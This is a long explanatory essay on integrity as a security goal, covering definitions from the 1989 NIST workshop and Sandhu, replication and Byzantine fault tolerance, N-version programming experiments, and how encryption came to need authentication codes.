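# Integrity in Computing: How Systems Guard Against Corruption, and Whether a Mature Principle Exists

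## What does integrity mean in computer security?

Computer security protects information, and the machines that store and process it, from misuse and failure. Textbooks group its aims under confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the "CIA triad". The National Research Council's 1991 report on American computer security, *Computers at Risk*, defines confidentiality as control over who gets to read information, integrity as the assurance that information and programs change only in specified and authorised ways, and availability as the assurance that authorised users keep their access.

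A bank balance shows how confidentiality, integrity and availability can fail separately. Suppose a customer has $2,000 on deposit. If a stranger learns the figure, confidentiality has failed, though the record is still correct and the customer can still spend the money. If a thief or a faulty program changes the record to $200, integrity has failed, even if nobody outside the bank ever sees the account. If the bank's computers go down for a weekend and the customer can't reach the balance, availability has failed, though the balance may stay secret and correct.

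Failure to meet one security goal can also undermine another. The National Research Council pointed out that a telephone exchange can lose the odd billing record without lasting harm, but corruption of its control programs would stop it from connecting calls.

### The claim that integrity is unfinished

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, argue that computing has dealt with two of these goals and still has to deal with integrity. Barath Raghavan is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California and an engineer at the internet company Fastly. Bruce Schneier writes about security and cryptography and lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School. "We addressed availability despite failures through replication and decentralization," they write. Replication means keeping several copies so that a system survives the loss of some. They also write, "We addressed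 confidentiality despite breaches using authenticated encryption", which is encryption that also detects any change to the message. They then add, "Now we need to address integrity despite corruption."

Engineers have built systems that tolerate disk failures and eavesdropping. A replicated service keeps running when a disk fails, and an encrypted message stays unreadable to an eavesdropper who copies it. Similarly, integrity despite corruption would mean that a system keeps producing right results while some of its data, programs or parts are wrong, which is much more than detecting that a file has changed.

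The column is mainly about AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in a loop. Raghavan and Schneier doubt that the familiar tools work for agents, asking "how do you checksum a thought?" A checksum is a short number computed from a file that almost always changes if the file is accidentally altered.

Schneier had already made the general case in *The Age of Integrity*, an essay on the Schneier on Security site. Schneier sees language as one obstacle, because English has no everyday adjective for a system with integrity, as it has "available" and "confidential" for the other two properties. Schneier proposes "integrous", a word that the Oxford English Dictionary records from the mid-1600s and marks as obsolete, and calls for research into integrous system design. The open problems include how to test and measure integrity, how to build sensors whose readings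 others can verify, and how to recover after a breach. Schneier compares the task with the one that faced the designers of the early internet, who asked whether they could build an available network out of parts that fail. Schneier considers it neither obviously possible nor obviously impossible to build an integrous one "in a world of integrity failures".

In the essay, Schneier counts several existing features of computing as integrity measures, including the undo button, the reboot that returns a machine to a known good state, and the routines that catch hard-drive errors. Schneier's position on how much is missing varies. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025) ends with the view that the tools for building systems with integrity "already exist" and that the field needs a change of mindset. The column with Raghavan leaves open whether the architecture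 of present AI "permits integrity at all". Both could be true if the tools work for ordinary data but fail for language models. In that case, "we need to address" covers two different complaints, that nobody knows how to provide integrity and that too few people bother.

One of Schneier's recurring examples involves no attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its customers' Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) of its inquiry, the software on each machine expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21, so the program read memory outside its bounds and the machine crashed. Four earlier updates of the same kind, in March and April, had worked. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, as reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* coverage. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, yet the crashes disrupted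 hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that an attacker could not have exploited the bug.

At the RSAC security conference in March 2026, Schneier granted that "there was no malicious actor" but still called the outage "definitely an integrity failure", according to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026). Not everyone would classify it that way. The victims noticed a loss of availability, and nobody had tampered with the file in transit from a company they had authorised to send such files. Whether the outage was an integrity failure depends on how integrity is defined.

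### A workshop without a definition

Specialists had tried to settle the meaning of integrity long before. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson argued that security research served the military's interest in secrecy and neglected the commercial interest in correct records, and the field took notice. In January 1989, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, held a workshop on data integrity, which 66 people attended. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989) describes the workshop.

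A working group under the consultant Robert Courtney had circulated a draft definition under which data, equipment or even people have integrity when they "meet an a priori expectation of quality" that is adequate for the purpose. Courtney described this as freedom from unpleasant surprise. Under this definition, poor data can have integrity if its users know how poor it is, and data either has integrity or does not.

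The five discussion groups gave the draft a mixed reception. One group expressed it as a formula, in which qᵢ is the measured quality of the data's i-th measurable attribute, such as accuracy or self-consistency, and eᵢ is the quality the user expected. Under Courtney's rule, the data passes only if qᵢ ≥ eᵢ for every i. The group found this too rigid as a universal rule because it weighs all attributes equally and leaves out confidence in the measurements. They proposed replacing it with a general function of expectation, measurement and confidence.

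The same group also denied that the result should be called integrity. People have expectations about secrecy and uptime too, so a definition based on expectation would also cover those two goals. Another group got so stuck that it defined a placeholder, "property P", so it could move on to the next agenda item. A thing has property P if it satisfies a given specification with a given probability.

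The workshop agreed on a list of objectives and a list of useful mechanisms, including audit trails and separation of duties, which means splitting a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. It did not agree on a definition of integrity, and the follow-up workshops NIST had planned never took place.

### Sandhu's five definitions

Four years later, Ravi Sandhu of George Mason University tried to reconcile the competing views in *On Five Definitions of Data Integrity* (1993). He treated none of them as wrong and arranged them from broadest to most restrictive.

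Under the broadest definition, from the 1989 draft that Sandhu credits to Courtney and Willis Ware, data has integrity to the extent that its quality meets users' expectations. Data can therefore lose integrity because nobody updates it. Schneier on Security lists among integrity failures the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, in which a control-room process failed to refresh properly and 55 million people were affected. Computer scientists call the requirement that something good must happen "liveness" and the requirement that something bad must not happen "safety". Sandhu's other four definitions deal only with safety.

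The quality definition doesn't explain what quality is. A panel discussed Sandhu's paper at the workshop where it appeared, and the participants felt that without widely used measures of data quality, which did not exist, the definition was "almost vacuous". Sandhu did settle the 1989 dispute over whether integrity comes in degrees. The real state of the data always falls some distance short of a perfect state. One side was describing that distance, and the other was describing whether it was tolerable.

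Sandhu and Sushil Jajodia define integrity as concerning the improper modification of information. Modification includes inserting and deleting data as well as changing it, and the definition covers detecting bad changes as well as preventing them. It excludes data that merely goes stale. Each organisation must decide what "improper" means, because Sandhu thinks no universal answer is possible. The word was chosen over "unauthorised" because Sandhu saw ample evidence that most integrity problems come from "well meaning actions of authorized individuals" trying to do their jobs.

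The European and Canadian security criteria of the early 1990s defined integrity narrowly, as protection against unauthorised modification. A change is usually considered authorised if the system's access rules permit it. That makes the definition easier to enforce, but it leaves out CrowdStrike's faulty update and a clerk's typing error, which are both authorised changes. It also leaves out any change that is permitted only because an administrator set the access rules wrongly. Sandhu judged the definition too narrow for this last reason alone.

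In 1977 the security researcher K. J. Biba defined integrity even more narrowly, as stopping the flow of information from less trusted sources to more trusted ones. Sandhu treats this definition as a special case of preventing unauthorised modification.

The most restrictive definition comes from networking and requires that data not change, or at least that any change be detectable. It covers both accidents and attacks, and nobody has to judge motives or permissions. It doesn't require the data to have been correct to begin with, and it doesn't allow for legitimate changes. It therefore suits a message sent from one computer to another but not a bank balance, which has to change every time the customer spends money.

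Although Sandhu does not put it this way, the items on this list that cover more are also harder to check. A machine can compare two copies of a message without knowing what the message is about, but checking data against its users' expectations requires someone to know what they wanted. The 1989 workshop offers some support for this, since only one of its five groups, the one on telecommunications, reported that it could protect integrity to high levels of confidence without major technical advances.

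People still disagree about what integrity means. NIST's online glossary lists about two dozen definitions of it from the agency's own publications, many of them nearly identical. They range from the ability to detect "even minute changes" in data to a measure of the trust users can place in the correctness of a navigation signal. Mayfield, Roskos and colleagues concluded in *Integrity in Automated Information Systems* (1991) that the field did not need a single definition.

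Schneier uses "integrity" in most of the senses Sandhu covers. In the narrow sense, it means that nobody has tampered with the data. In Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, it also includes the "accuracy, completeness, and quality of data". This is close to Courtney's draft and revives the 1989 worry that the term would expand to include neighbouring concepts. In 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users other people's conversations. The Schneier on Security essay on AI agents counts this as an integrity failure, though most people would call it a breach of confidentiality.

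A middle course is to extend Sandhu and Jajodia's sense of integrity beyond data. Integrity is then the property that data, programs and results have not been improperly changed, and corruption is any loss of integrity, whether caused by an accident, a faulty program or an attacker. An author who uses integrity to mean correctness is making a broader claim, which needs stronger evidence.

### Three kinds of corruption

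Arguments about integrity often go wrong because the two sides have different failures in mind. Three are worth keeping apart.

In one kind of integrity failure, the data starts out correct and something alters it later, as when a thief edits a balance in a bank's database or a failing disk garbles it. Because a correct version once existed, a defender who kept a copy of it, or a trustworthy fingerprint, can in principle detect the damage by comparison.

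In another, a person or program authorized to change the data changes it improperly. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) describes a case from April 2024, when Citigroup staff credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the error, and a third caught it 90 minutes after the bank had posted the entry. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said that its other controls would have stopped any payment. Comparing copies of the ledger would not have caught the error, because every copy would have held the same wrong number. Catching it required some idea of what a plausible entry looks like. CrowdStrike's update is another example of this kind of failure.

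The remaining kind is data that was false or hostile when it arrived. In 2018 a faulty sensor led the automatic flight control of a Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The system had never held a correct version of the reading. Clark and Wilson told the 1989 workshop that a computer can only preserve the integrity of data once somebody has checked it against the outside world. Hostile input is worse than a broken sensor because its author chooses it to do damage. The example that most troubles Raghavan and Schneier is prompt injection, in which a language model wrongly treats text in its input as instructions.

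The same incident can be of different kinds for different organizations. In 2020 Russian hackers broke into the process that the software company SolarWinds used to package its products, and malicious code went out to 18,000 customers. At SolarWinds, the hackers had altered good software, while the customers received software that was already malicious from a supplier they trusted.

### A working test for a mature principle

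Raghavan and Schneier do not say what counts as having "addressed" a security goal, and without a standard nobody can judge whether their claim is true. The test below for a mature principle is this reference's own, not an established standard. A principle passes if it meets four conditions.

1. It has a definition that people or machines can check. The 1989 workshop shows the cost of doing without one: the specialists agreed on objectives and mechanisms, but models of integrity are difficult to evaluate, as Ruthberg and Polk noted, while nobody agrees on the definition.
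2. It has a mechanism that works across applications. After the outage CrowdStrike added a check on the number of input fields in that type of file. That was a sensible repair, and it is of no use to a bank.
3. It has stated assumptions, with proof or measurement behind them. The National Research Council gives a model from availability, a rule that no input from an ordinary user may stop the system from serving somebody else. The rule covers malicious and careless users and does not cover a person who cuts the telephone line, so anyone relying on it knows where the protection ends.
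4. It is in routine use, so that ordinary systems get the protection without a specialist designing it afresh each time.

The fourth condition is the most open to dispute, because meeting it depends on habit and money as much as knowledge. A critic who cares only whether a method exists could drop it, which would make it easier to call any of the three goals, including integrity, finished.

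## How did replication secure availability, and what does it assume?

Replication, which Raghavan and Schneier credit with securing availability, dates from a time when computers ran on vacuum tubes that kept burning out. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann published a way to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and added components that passed on whatever most of their inputs agreed on, so a few wrong wires in a bundle did not change the result. Thicker bundles made errors rarer, provided that each part failed seldom enough and that the parts failed independently.

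Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, applied similar thinking to communications in 1964, when American planners feared that a nuclear strike on a few switching centres would disable the telephone network. He proposed a mesh in which each station connects to several neighbours and sends messages in small blocks, routing them around damage. His simulations suggested that about three times the minimum number of links would keep most surviving stations connected even after heavy losses.

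Spare routes are enough for a network that only has to carry messages. A bank's ledger is harder to keep available because it changes all day, and a copy that has missed an hour of payments is a poor replacement.

### Keeping the copies identical

The general method for keeping such copies consistent is state-machine replication. The classic account is *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, a 1990 tutorial by Fred Schneider of Cornell University. A state machine is a program that holds some stored values and changes them only when a command arrives. Its output must depend only on the sequence of commands. If every copy starts in the same state, and every working copy receives all the commands and carries them out in the same order, the working copies will hold the same values and give the same answers, so if one fails another can take over.

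The order of commands matters. Suppose three computers each record a customer's $2,000 balance, and two commands arrive close together: book a $100 deposit, and pay 1% interest. A copy that books the deposit first ends at $2,121, while a copy that pays the interest first ends at $2,120. The copies now disagree, although neither has a fault. To prevent this, the system numbers each command, and a copy acts on a command only once it knows that no lower-numbered one can still arrive.

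Output must depend only on the commands, so a replicated program must not read a sensor for itself, since each copy would take its reading at a slightly different moment. Schneider instead has a separate program read the sensor and send the value to all the copies as an ordinary command. The copies then all work from the same number, even when the sensor is broken and the number is wrong.

### How many copies?

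A service can survive f failures with f + 1 copies if failed computers stop without first giving wrong answers and the others can tell that they have stopped. After f failures, one correct copy remains. In practice, engineers often use 2f + 1 copies even against crashes, because a crashed computer looks the same as a slow one over a real network. Requiring a majority prevents the two halves of a divided system from each continuing to operate independently.

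If a failed copy can give wrong answers, a system needs at least 2f + 1 copies and a vote to tolerate f faulty ones. With five copies, the three right ones outvote the two wrong ones even if the wrong ones agree. A single vote-counting machine would be one more thing that could fail, so some systems have the customer's own computer count the votes.

A vote settles the answer only if the working copies all received the same commands. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease, then at the research institute SRI International, showed how hard that is to guarantee. They imagined generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. The traitors stand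 for components that fail by sending different information to different parts of the system. Computer scientists now call any such arbitrary failure a Byzantine fault.

Three generals cannot tolerate even one traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports being told to retreat. If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent the lieutenants different orders, Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages and so must still attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2, ordered to retreat, must retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

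A fourth general fixes this. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order they received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three values they have. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one has two true values and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three values, so they reach the same decision.

Withstanding m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals. Suppose a method let 3m generals withstand m traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing m of the 3m parts, and one traitor among the three would control only m parts. So three generals could withstand one traitor, which is impossible.

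Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, since a lieutenant can no longer misreport a signed order. Lamport and colleagues show that agreement is then possible with any number of traitors. Their method assumes that a general can notice when a message has not arrived. For computers, this requires a known maximum message delay and clocks that roughly agree, and the internet guarantees neither.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) dropped that assumption and allowed the network to lose, delay, duplicate or reorder messages. It used signatures and still needed 3f + 1 copies, for a different reason. If up to f of n copies may be faulty, the system has to act after hearing from n − f, because the faulty ones may never answer. But the f silent copies may only be slow, and the f faulty ones may be among those that answered. That leaves n − 2f honest answers, which must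 outnumber the f faulty ones, so n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

In their protocol, one copy, the primary, proposes a number for each command. The other copies exchange messages about which command they received under that number, and a copy proceeds only when 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 copies, including itself, report the same command. Any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 members, so at least one honest copy is in both. An honest copy never backs two commands for the same number, so a dishonest primary cannot get two different ledgers approved. A second round of messages preserves the order if the copies have to replace the primary. The customer's computer accepts a result once f + 1 copies return it, because at least one of them must be honest.

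The usual objection to this kind of replication had been that it was slow. Castro and Liskov built a replicated file server that ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one on a standard benchmark. Liskov (2010) later described the protocol as an extension of Viewstamped Replication, an earlier system from the same group. The number of copies needed also depends on what else the designers trust. In *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Veronese, Correia and colleagues bring it back to 2f + 1 by adding a small trusted component that they assume an attacker cannot corrupt.

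### Voting protects integrity too

This complicates the claim that computing has dealt with availability but not integrity. Of the three thresholds, only f + 1 concerns availability alone. In 1999, Castro and Liskov had a working system that protected both availability and integrity, with a proof that clients eventually get replies and that the replies are correct, even when up to f copies are corrupt in any way.

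Comparing the results of two programs can reveal an error, but not which program is wrong. The Swedish railways ran signalling around Gothenburg on two programs, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 also compared two programs and disconnected when the gap between them grew too large, leaving the crew to rely on backup procedures. Both designs gave up availability to protect integrity. A third program and a vote could have preserved both if only one program failed.

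But voting only protects the integrity of the computation. The replicas can outvote a disk that garbles one copy of a balance, but they will all accept an authorised clerk's mistake, like the one at Citigroup. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client can write garbage into a shared file, so their system checks who is allowed to write and lets that permission be withdrawn. Lamport and colleagues warn that a broken input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method can only ensure that every processor uses the same one. They recommend that a missile defence system have several separate radars as well as several computers, so that the vote also covers the radar readings.

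So replication already covers much of the damage that happens to good data after it arrives, and does little about the other kinds.

### When copies fail together

All of these thresholds are stated in terms of f, the number of failures tolerated, and none of them includes the probability that more than f failures will happen at once. Schneider favors stating f explicitly because it makes the assumption visible, and leaves designers to choose f from statistics on their components. The usual calculation for choosing f assumes that failures are independent.

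If three copies are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three are down together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or one part in a million. A majority is down when exactly two copies are down, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are. This happens 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ of the time, or about 0.03%.

Suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that affects every copy at once, such as a power cut or a bug in the program they all run. If each copy is down 1% of the time, all of them are down together at least 0.1% of the time, however many copies the owner buys.

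| | Independent failures | One failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 1% (about 88 hours a year) | 1% (about 88 hours a year) |
| All three copies fail | 0.0001% (about 32 seconds a year) | 0.1% (about 9 hours a year) |
| A majority fails | 0.03% (about 2.6 hours a year) | 0.12% (about 11 hours a year) |

A small shared cause of failure makes the risk a thousand times worse for someone who needs only one copy to survive, but about four times worse for someone relying on a vote. The CrowdStrike update was an almost pure example of a shared cause. A hospital with three Windows servers running the same security software could have lost all three within minutes.

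Failures from physical wear are reasonably close to independent, although they can also share a cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Replication protects less well against software bugs, because identical copies of a program contain the same bugs and fail on the same inputs. One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a vote among them. This assumes that the teams make different mistakes.

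John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at the two universities each write a program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared every result with that of a separate, heavily tested program.

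Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two cases. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates that Knight and Leveson published would imply just under 130 cases with two or more failures, about a tenth of the observed number. Their test statistic, which measures how many standard deviations the observed count lies above that prediction, was 100.51; 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

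The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles works as well as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. The preliminary analysis found that every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a bad teacher at one university could not alone explain them.

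The result angered supporters of the method, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several former students. They objected that the programmers were students, the process was casual, 200 tests were too few and the problem was too small. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments that published failure rates. The later Los Angeles study, which the critics cited as contrary evidence, had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures coincided, even though different faults can make programs fail on the same hard input. Knight and Leveson were not neutral, but their strongest evidence came from a NASA-led project that also tested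 independence, using 20 programs from four universities, and rejected it. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on that project's team.

Neither side showed that voting among versions is useless. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed 0.0007 of the time on average, while a vote among three failed 0.00004 of the time, about 17 times less often. If failures had been independent, their published rates imply that the vote would have failed only about 0.000001 of the time, so the actual rate was roughly 40 times higher than expected. They cautioned that their result held for the one application they had tried.

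Systems that need extreme reliability face the problem that nobody can directly measure how often versions fail together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the levels that life-critical systems require. The usual target for critical systems on airliners is at most one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Cost was the other obstacle, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have now made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions again. But versions from models that share errors would have the correlated failures that Knight and Leveson found. Voting among models trained on separate data has the same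 limitation if those models share errors.

### Attackers go after every copy

Unlike a hardware fault, an attacker who has found a way into one copy will naturally try the same method on the others.

Schneider and Zhou (2005), in *Implementing trustworthy services using replicated state machines*, argue that an attack cannot be treated as just another cause of failure. A Byzantine fault may be any behaviour, including malicious behaviour, but a system that tolerates Byzantine faults does not necessarily tolerate attacks. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter, explains that physically separate machines tend to fail separately, but an attack that compromises one copy would probably compromise the rest if repeated. Done in the straightforward way, replication "improves fault-tolerance but does not enhance a system's tolerance to attack". In the sum above, the shared portion of failures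 would rise from one in ten to nearly all, and three copies would be hardly better than one.

An attacker can also target the other assumptions. Some earlier systems expelled any copy that seemed too slow. Castro and Liskov observe that an attacker could delay honest copies until the group expelled them, which is generally easier than breaking into them. Their own protocol relies on timing only to ensure that answers eventually arrive, not to ensure that they are correct.

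Castro and Liskov recognised that an attack could be repeated across machines. For the machines to fail independently, they wrote, each would need a different implementation of the service, a different operating system, a different root password and a different administrator. Few organisations would want to pay for four implementations, four operating systems and four administrators.

Schneider and several colleagues looked for ways to make the copies differ that took less work. Pucella and Schneider point out in *Independence From Obfuscation* that attacks typically depend on details such as where a program keeps things in memory. A tool can shuffle those details automatically without changing what the program does. In *Proactive Obfuscation*, Roeder and Schneider also restart the copies periodically, with a freshly shuffled version each time. The restarts help limit how many copies an attacker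 can control at once, which makes it more plausible that the number stays at or below f. They tried the idea on a firewall and a storage service. But because shuffling preserves what the program does, it also preserves any mistake in the program's logic, and an attack on such a mistake would still work on every copy.

Replication also makes confidentiality harder to protect, since every extra copy gives a thief another place to look. Schneider adds that the copies may need secret keys, for instance to prove to outsiders where an answer came from, and that each copy would then have to protect its key. Schneider and Zhou use threshold cryptography, which splits a secret key into shares so that the copies can use it only when a set number of them cooperate. They call the result distributed trust, meaning that users trust the whole group more than they trust any one member.

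## How did encryption secure confidentiality, and why did it need an integrity check?

Encryption makes a stolen copy of data unreadable. The sender scrambles a message with a key, a secret string of bits, and only someone with the right key can recover the message. The owner then has to guard a short key instead of everything it protects, and the same method works for a bank balance and a photograph.

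For most of history, encryption was not dependable. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, noted that until the twentieth century someone had eventually broken every proposed cipher. Encryption became a general principle once cryptographers could define exactly what it should achieve and give mathematical reasons to think that a cipher achieved it.

### What counts as secret

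Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave an exact definition of secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). According to Diffie (2015), both this work and Shannon's better-known theory of communication grew out of a classified 1945 report on cryptography.

Shannon compared what an eavesdropper believes before and after seeing the encrypted message, or ciphertext. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message m and every ciphertext c,

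P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m).

An eavesdropper who gave the message a 30% chance of being "SELL" still gives it 30% after intercepting the ciphertext.

The one-time pad meets this definition. Sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message. The sender combines the two bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ, and the receiver combines the resulting ciphertext with the key in the same way to recover the message. For each possible message of that length, exactly one key would have produced the ciphertext, and all keys are equally likely, so an eavesdropper can't rule out any message of that length.

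Perfect secrecy requires a long key, because there must be at least as many possible keys as possible messages. With fewer keys, an eavesdropper could try every key on the ciphertext and rule out at least one message, which perfect secrecy does not allow, because seeing the ciphertext must not change the probability of any message. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte in perfect secrecy must therefore first share a gigabyte-long key, and they can use it only once.

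Most ciphers are only computationally secure. Diffie and Hellman used this term for a cipher that an attacker with unlimited computing power could break, but only with an impossibly large amount of computation. They had in mind keys of a few hundred bits.

Users still had to deliver those keys in advance, by courier or registered mail. A group of n users contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 people who all want private conversations with one another need 499,500 keys. Diffie and Hellman proposed a way for two strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the prime 23 and the base 5. Alice picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. Bob picks 13 and sends the remainder of 5¹³, which is 21. Alice then raises 21 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 13, and both get the remainder 18, because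 both have computed 5⁷⁸. An eavesdropper sees only 23, 5, 8 and 21. Trying every exponent takes moments with numbers this small, but nobody has published a practical way to find the secret exponents on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) defined security for ciphers that an attacker could in principle break. They required that an attacker with limited computing power find it hard to extract any information about the message. Cryptographers now usually state this as a game in which the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one of them, picked by a coin toss, and guesses which it was. The cipher is secure if no attacker with limited computing power guesses right noticeably more than half the time.

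A public-key cipher that always encrypts the same message in the same way cannot pass, because the attacker could encrypt both candidates with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random. Their public key contains N, the product of two secret primes, and y, a number that is not a square modulo N, though no known quick test reveals this to an outsider. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random r and sends r² mod N for 0 or yr² mod N for 1. Anyone who knows the primes can easily tell whether the number sent is a square, and so read the bit, but there is no known efficient way to do this without them.

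The security proof is a reduction: it turns any successful attack into a solution of a problem believed to be hard. For a one-bit message, winning the game is the same as telling squares from non-squares. For a message of n bits, the proof changes one candidate message into the other a single bit at a time. If the attacker can tell the two candidates apart with advantage ε, then at least one of those steps must contribute an advantage of ε/n or more, and the attacker's program can again be used to tell squares from non-squares. The proof does not show that the cipher is unbreakable, only that breaking it would also solve the problem about squares.

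### Secret and still altered

Blum and Goldwasser, in *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information*, built a faster scheme whose secrecy holds unless someone can factor large numbers efficiently. They proved this against a "passive" adversary, who only eavesdrops. Even perfect secrecy doesn't stop an attacker from changing messages.

Suppose a company sends its bank the order PAY 100, encrypted with a one-time pad. Computers store the character 1 as the byte 31 in hexadecimal, or 00110001, and the character 9 as 39, or 00111001. The two differ in one bit. If the key byte at that position is 5C, the ciphertext byte is 6D. An attacker who knows how the company lays out its orders flips that bit of the ciphertext in transit, which turns 6D into 65. The bank combines 65 with 5C, gets 39, and reads PAY 900.

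The attacker has learned nothing about the message, because the altered ciphertext comes entirely from the original and carries no further information. The secrecy is still perfect by Shannon's definition. If the digit had been a 0, the same flip would have made it an 8.

Goldwasser and Micali's scheme has the same weakness. Anyone can flip an encrypted bit by multiplying it by the public number y. A 0 is encrypted as a square r² and a 1 as yr², so multiplying by y turns r² into yr², and yr² into (yr)², which is again a square.

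Diffie and Hellman had described the danger in 1976 with an example in which an attacker injects noise on the line and changes "erase file 7" into "erase file 8". They suggested attaching the date and time and encrypting everything with a cipher in which a small change garbles much of the message, so that tampering would garble the date too. The date would also expose an attacker who replayed an old message.

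Their key exchange is also vulnerable to an attacker who controls the line. The attacker can replace Alice's 8 and Bob's 21 with the attacker's own numbers, agree on one key with Alice and another with Bob, and read everything they send each other. Confidentiality fails because neither Alice nor Bob checked that the numbers arrived unchanged. Web browsers prevent this by checking a digital signature, a value that only the holder of the website's secret key can make.

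### Message authentication codes

Systems usually protect content with a message authentication code, a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag received. Cryptographers call a code secure if an attacker who has obtained valid tags for many messages they chose can't produce a valid tag for a new message.

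For example, the key can be two random numbers a and b below the prime 1,009, and the tag on a number m can be am + b modulo 1,009. If a = 417 and b = 88, the tag on 100 is 419. An attacker who changes the 100 to 900 must also add 800a to the tag, modulo 1,009, but the old tag reveals nothing about a because b is random. To the attacker, all 1,009 possible tags are equally likely to be correct (the correct one is 40), so the forgery has a 1 in 1,009 chance of succeeding, however much computing power the attacker has.

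Like the pad, this key can safely be used for only one message. Poly1305, an authentication code that web browsers use, extends the idea to long messages, using the prime 2¹³⁰ − 5. Browsers derive fresh values of a and b for each message from one short key, so security again depends on a computational assumption.

For a message in transit, then, integrity has a definition as exact as that of secrecy, and proofs of the same kind. This is integrity only in the narrow networking sense, though, and the tag can't settle a dispute between two people who share a key. Diffie and Hellman worried about a dishonest stockbroker who forges clients' orders to hide unauthorised trades. Guarding against this requires the client's signature, which the broker can check but can't produce.

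### Encrypt first, then authenticate

Engineers combined ciphers and authentication codes in several ways before anyone had worked out which were safe. In 2000 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Chanathip Namprempre compared three of these combinations and asked whether each is secure with every secure cipher and every secure authentication code.

| Order | Used in | What holds in general |
|---|---|---|
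| Encrypt the message, and separately tag the message | SSH, for remote login | The tag may give away information about the message |
| Tag the message, then encrypt both | SSL, the early web protocol | An eavesdropper learns nothing, but an attacker may be able to alter the ciphertext unnoticed |
| Encrypt the message, then tag the ciphertext | IPsec, for private networks | Both secrecy and integrity hold |

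A tag computed on the message itself can leak information about it, because the definition of an authentication code doesn't require the tag to hide anything. Many good codes give identical messages identical tags, so an eavesdropper can tell when the sender repeats a message.

Tagging a message before encrypting it has a subtler fault, which is that the receiver must decrypt the message before checking it. Web servers worked this way for years, and some had slightly different error messages or response times depending on how an altered message failed. Attackers sent altered ciphertexts and used these differences to gradually work out secrets, such as the cookies that keep a user logged in, so a weak integrity check compromised confidentiality.

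If the sender encrypts first and tags the result, the receiver can check the tag and discard an altered message without decrypting it. Particular pairs of cipher and authentication code can also be safe in the other orders, but each pair needs its own proof.

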